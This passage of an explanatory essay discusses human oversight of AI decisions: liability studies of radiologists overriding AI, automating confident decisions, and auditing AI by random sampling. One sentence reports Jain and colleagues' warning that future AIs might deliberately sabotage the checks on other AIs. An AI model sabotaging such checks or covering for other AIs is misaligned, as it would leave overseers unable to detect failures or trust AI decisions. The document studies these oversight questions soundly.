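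Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe and shifting the blame for errors to the people overseeing them. Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they present evidence for democratic review that the planned oversight works.

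The experiments mostly support Green. Under Article 14, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but awareness is a poor substitute for judging the case independently. "Competence" could also mean a medical licence and ten years' experience. The senior radiologists who followed wrong advice in the mammography experiment had both. Still, Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight. Regulators who took that word seriously could ask an organisation how many of the AI's errors its reviewers correct and how many new ones they introduce, which would bring the law close to what Green wants.

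### The legal risk of disagreeing with an AI

Malpractice law may influence whether doctors override AI more than any rule about competence does. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, each against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had dismissed it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the case about bleeding in the brain and 78.7% in the case about lung cancer.

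Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. Telling jurors how often the AI wrongly gives a scan the all-clear lowered the second figure to a third. Bettelheim reports that information about error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

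The radiologist was wrong in both lawsuits, so the study measured the penalty for a bad override. A good override seldom leads to a lawsuit and brings the radiologist no benefit in court. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to follow up every flag, even one they are fairly sure is false. They also have slightly less reason to search a scan that the AI has cleared, since jurors were somewhat more forgiving when the AI had missed the problem too.

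Whether this pressure improves decisions depends on which overrides it prevents. A radiologist might normally dismiss 100 flags, of which ten are real. If fear of a lawsuit makes them order another scan every time, they find ten patients who need treatment and send 90 for scans they do not need. Accuracy falls sharply, but patients are better off if missing one real case is more than nine times as harmful as one needless scan. That may well be true for bleeding in the brain, but it may not be for a harmless nodule that leads to a biopsy.

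How people judge a physician who accepts or rejects an AI's advice also depends on whether the advice is standard. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy and asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to rate how reasonable the physician's choice of dose was, from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans gave 5.45 to a physician who accepted it and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly (5.16 and 5.03). German physicians, who advise the courts there in such cases, showed much the same pattern.

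This is fairly good news for patients whose doctors have outdated knowledge. The law favors following an AI that recommends current standard treatment, so a doctor who wants to overrule it has a reason to look up the guideline first. It is less helpful when the AI is right to recommend something unusual, because agreeing gives the doctor no extra legal protection.

Doctors might also respond by not consulting the AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a theoretical model in which physicians consult an AI mostly when they expect it to agree with them, because going against its advice in a difficult case would create evidence against them. They would then avoid using it in the cases where it could help most. This prediction becomes less relevant as hospitals run AI on every scan automatically.

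A hospital can reduce the legal risk without discouraging disagreement by having radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment with 282 mock jurors and the same brain case. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist had failed in their duty if they read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% thought so if the radiologist had read it both times. The second reading takes time, and hospitals might adopt the practice because it looks careful, whether or not it catches more errors.

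### Removing the person

If a person makes an AI's decisions less accurate and nothing else corrects this, the obvious remedy is to let the AI decide. Moehring suggests automating the decisions an AI is highly confident about and giving people the harder ones. Gérard Cachon, who studies the economics of business operations at Wharton, adds that careful checking becomes harder to pay for as AI improves. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and catches every error. A reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average if the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, but needs more than eight hours if it is wrong in one out of a hundred. Few people stay attentive that long.

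Somebody can be answerable for a decision without a person reviewing every case. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can bear legal and ethical responsibility and an algorithm cannot, but a hospital or a software company can also be responsible for a system that nobody checks case by case, just as a carmaker is responsible for its brakes.

Keeping a human reviewer can even weaken accountability. Bettelheim reports that after a death in Alabama, a court did not hold the developer of a heart-screening tool liable, because the tool's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The AMA wants lawmakers to shield physicians who use AI tools as intended, and to hold hospitals and others responsible for harmful errors by products they mandate. Unless the law moves in that direction, a company may keep a person in the loop mainly because blaming them is cheaper than insuring the software.

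Rare failures are a better reason for caution. An AI's accuracy on last year's cases is weak evidence of how well it will do after a hospital changes its scanners or a fraudster finds a new trick. Jain and colleagues also warn that future AIs might deliberately sabotage the checks on other AIs, and argue that society has far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AIs.

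A reviewer who looks at every case may not protect much against such failures, since most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice that their AI had broken down. Closely examining a random sample may work better. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a week and experts examine 400 of them without seeing its answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they should find about 20 errors, give or take four or five. If its accuracy drops to 90%, they should find about 40, which would be very unlikely if accuracy were still 95%. By then the AI will have made about 500 extra errors, so this method suits decisions that an organisation can reverse. Sampling also does nothing to preserve the skills of people who would have to take over if the AI stopped working altogether.

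The last objection is that for some decisions, there is no right answer that an AI could know better than people. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition better judges than an AI of what people want, and that people's values change. An accurate forecast of whether a defendant will miss a court date does not determine how much risk justifies jailing them.

People could make that choice once, when they set the algorithm's cutoff, so that the standard would be the same for everybody instead of varying with the judge. But no cutoff anticipates every situation. A judge may release a high-risk defendant who is the only caregiver for a disabled child. If the defendant then misses a court date, the override counts as an error in the statistics, though many people would think the judge was right.
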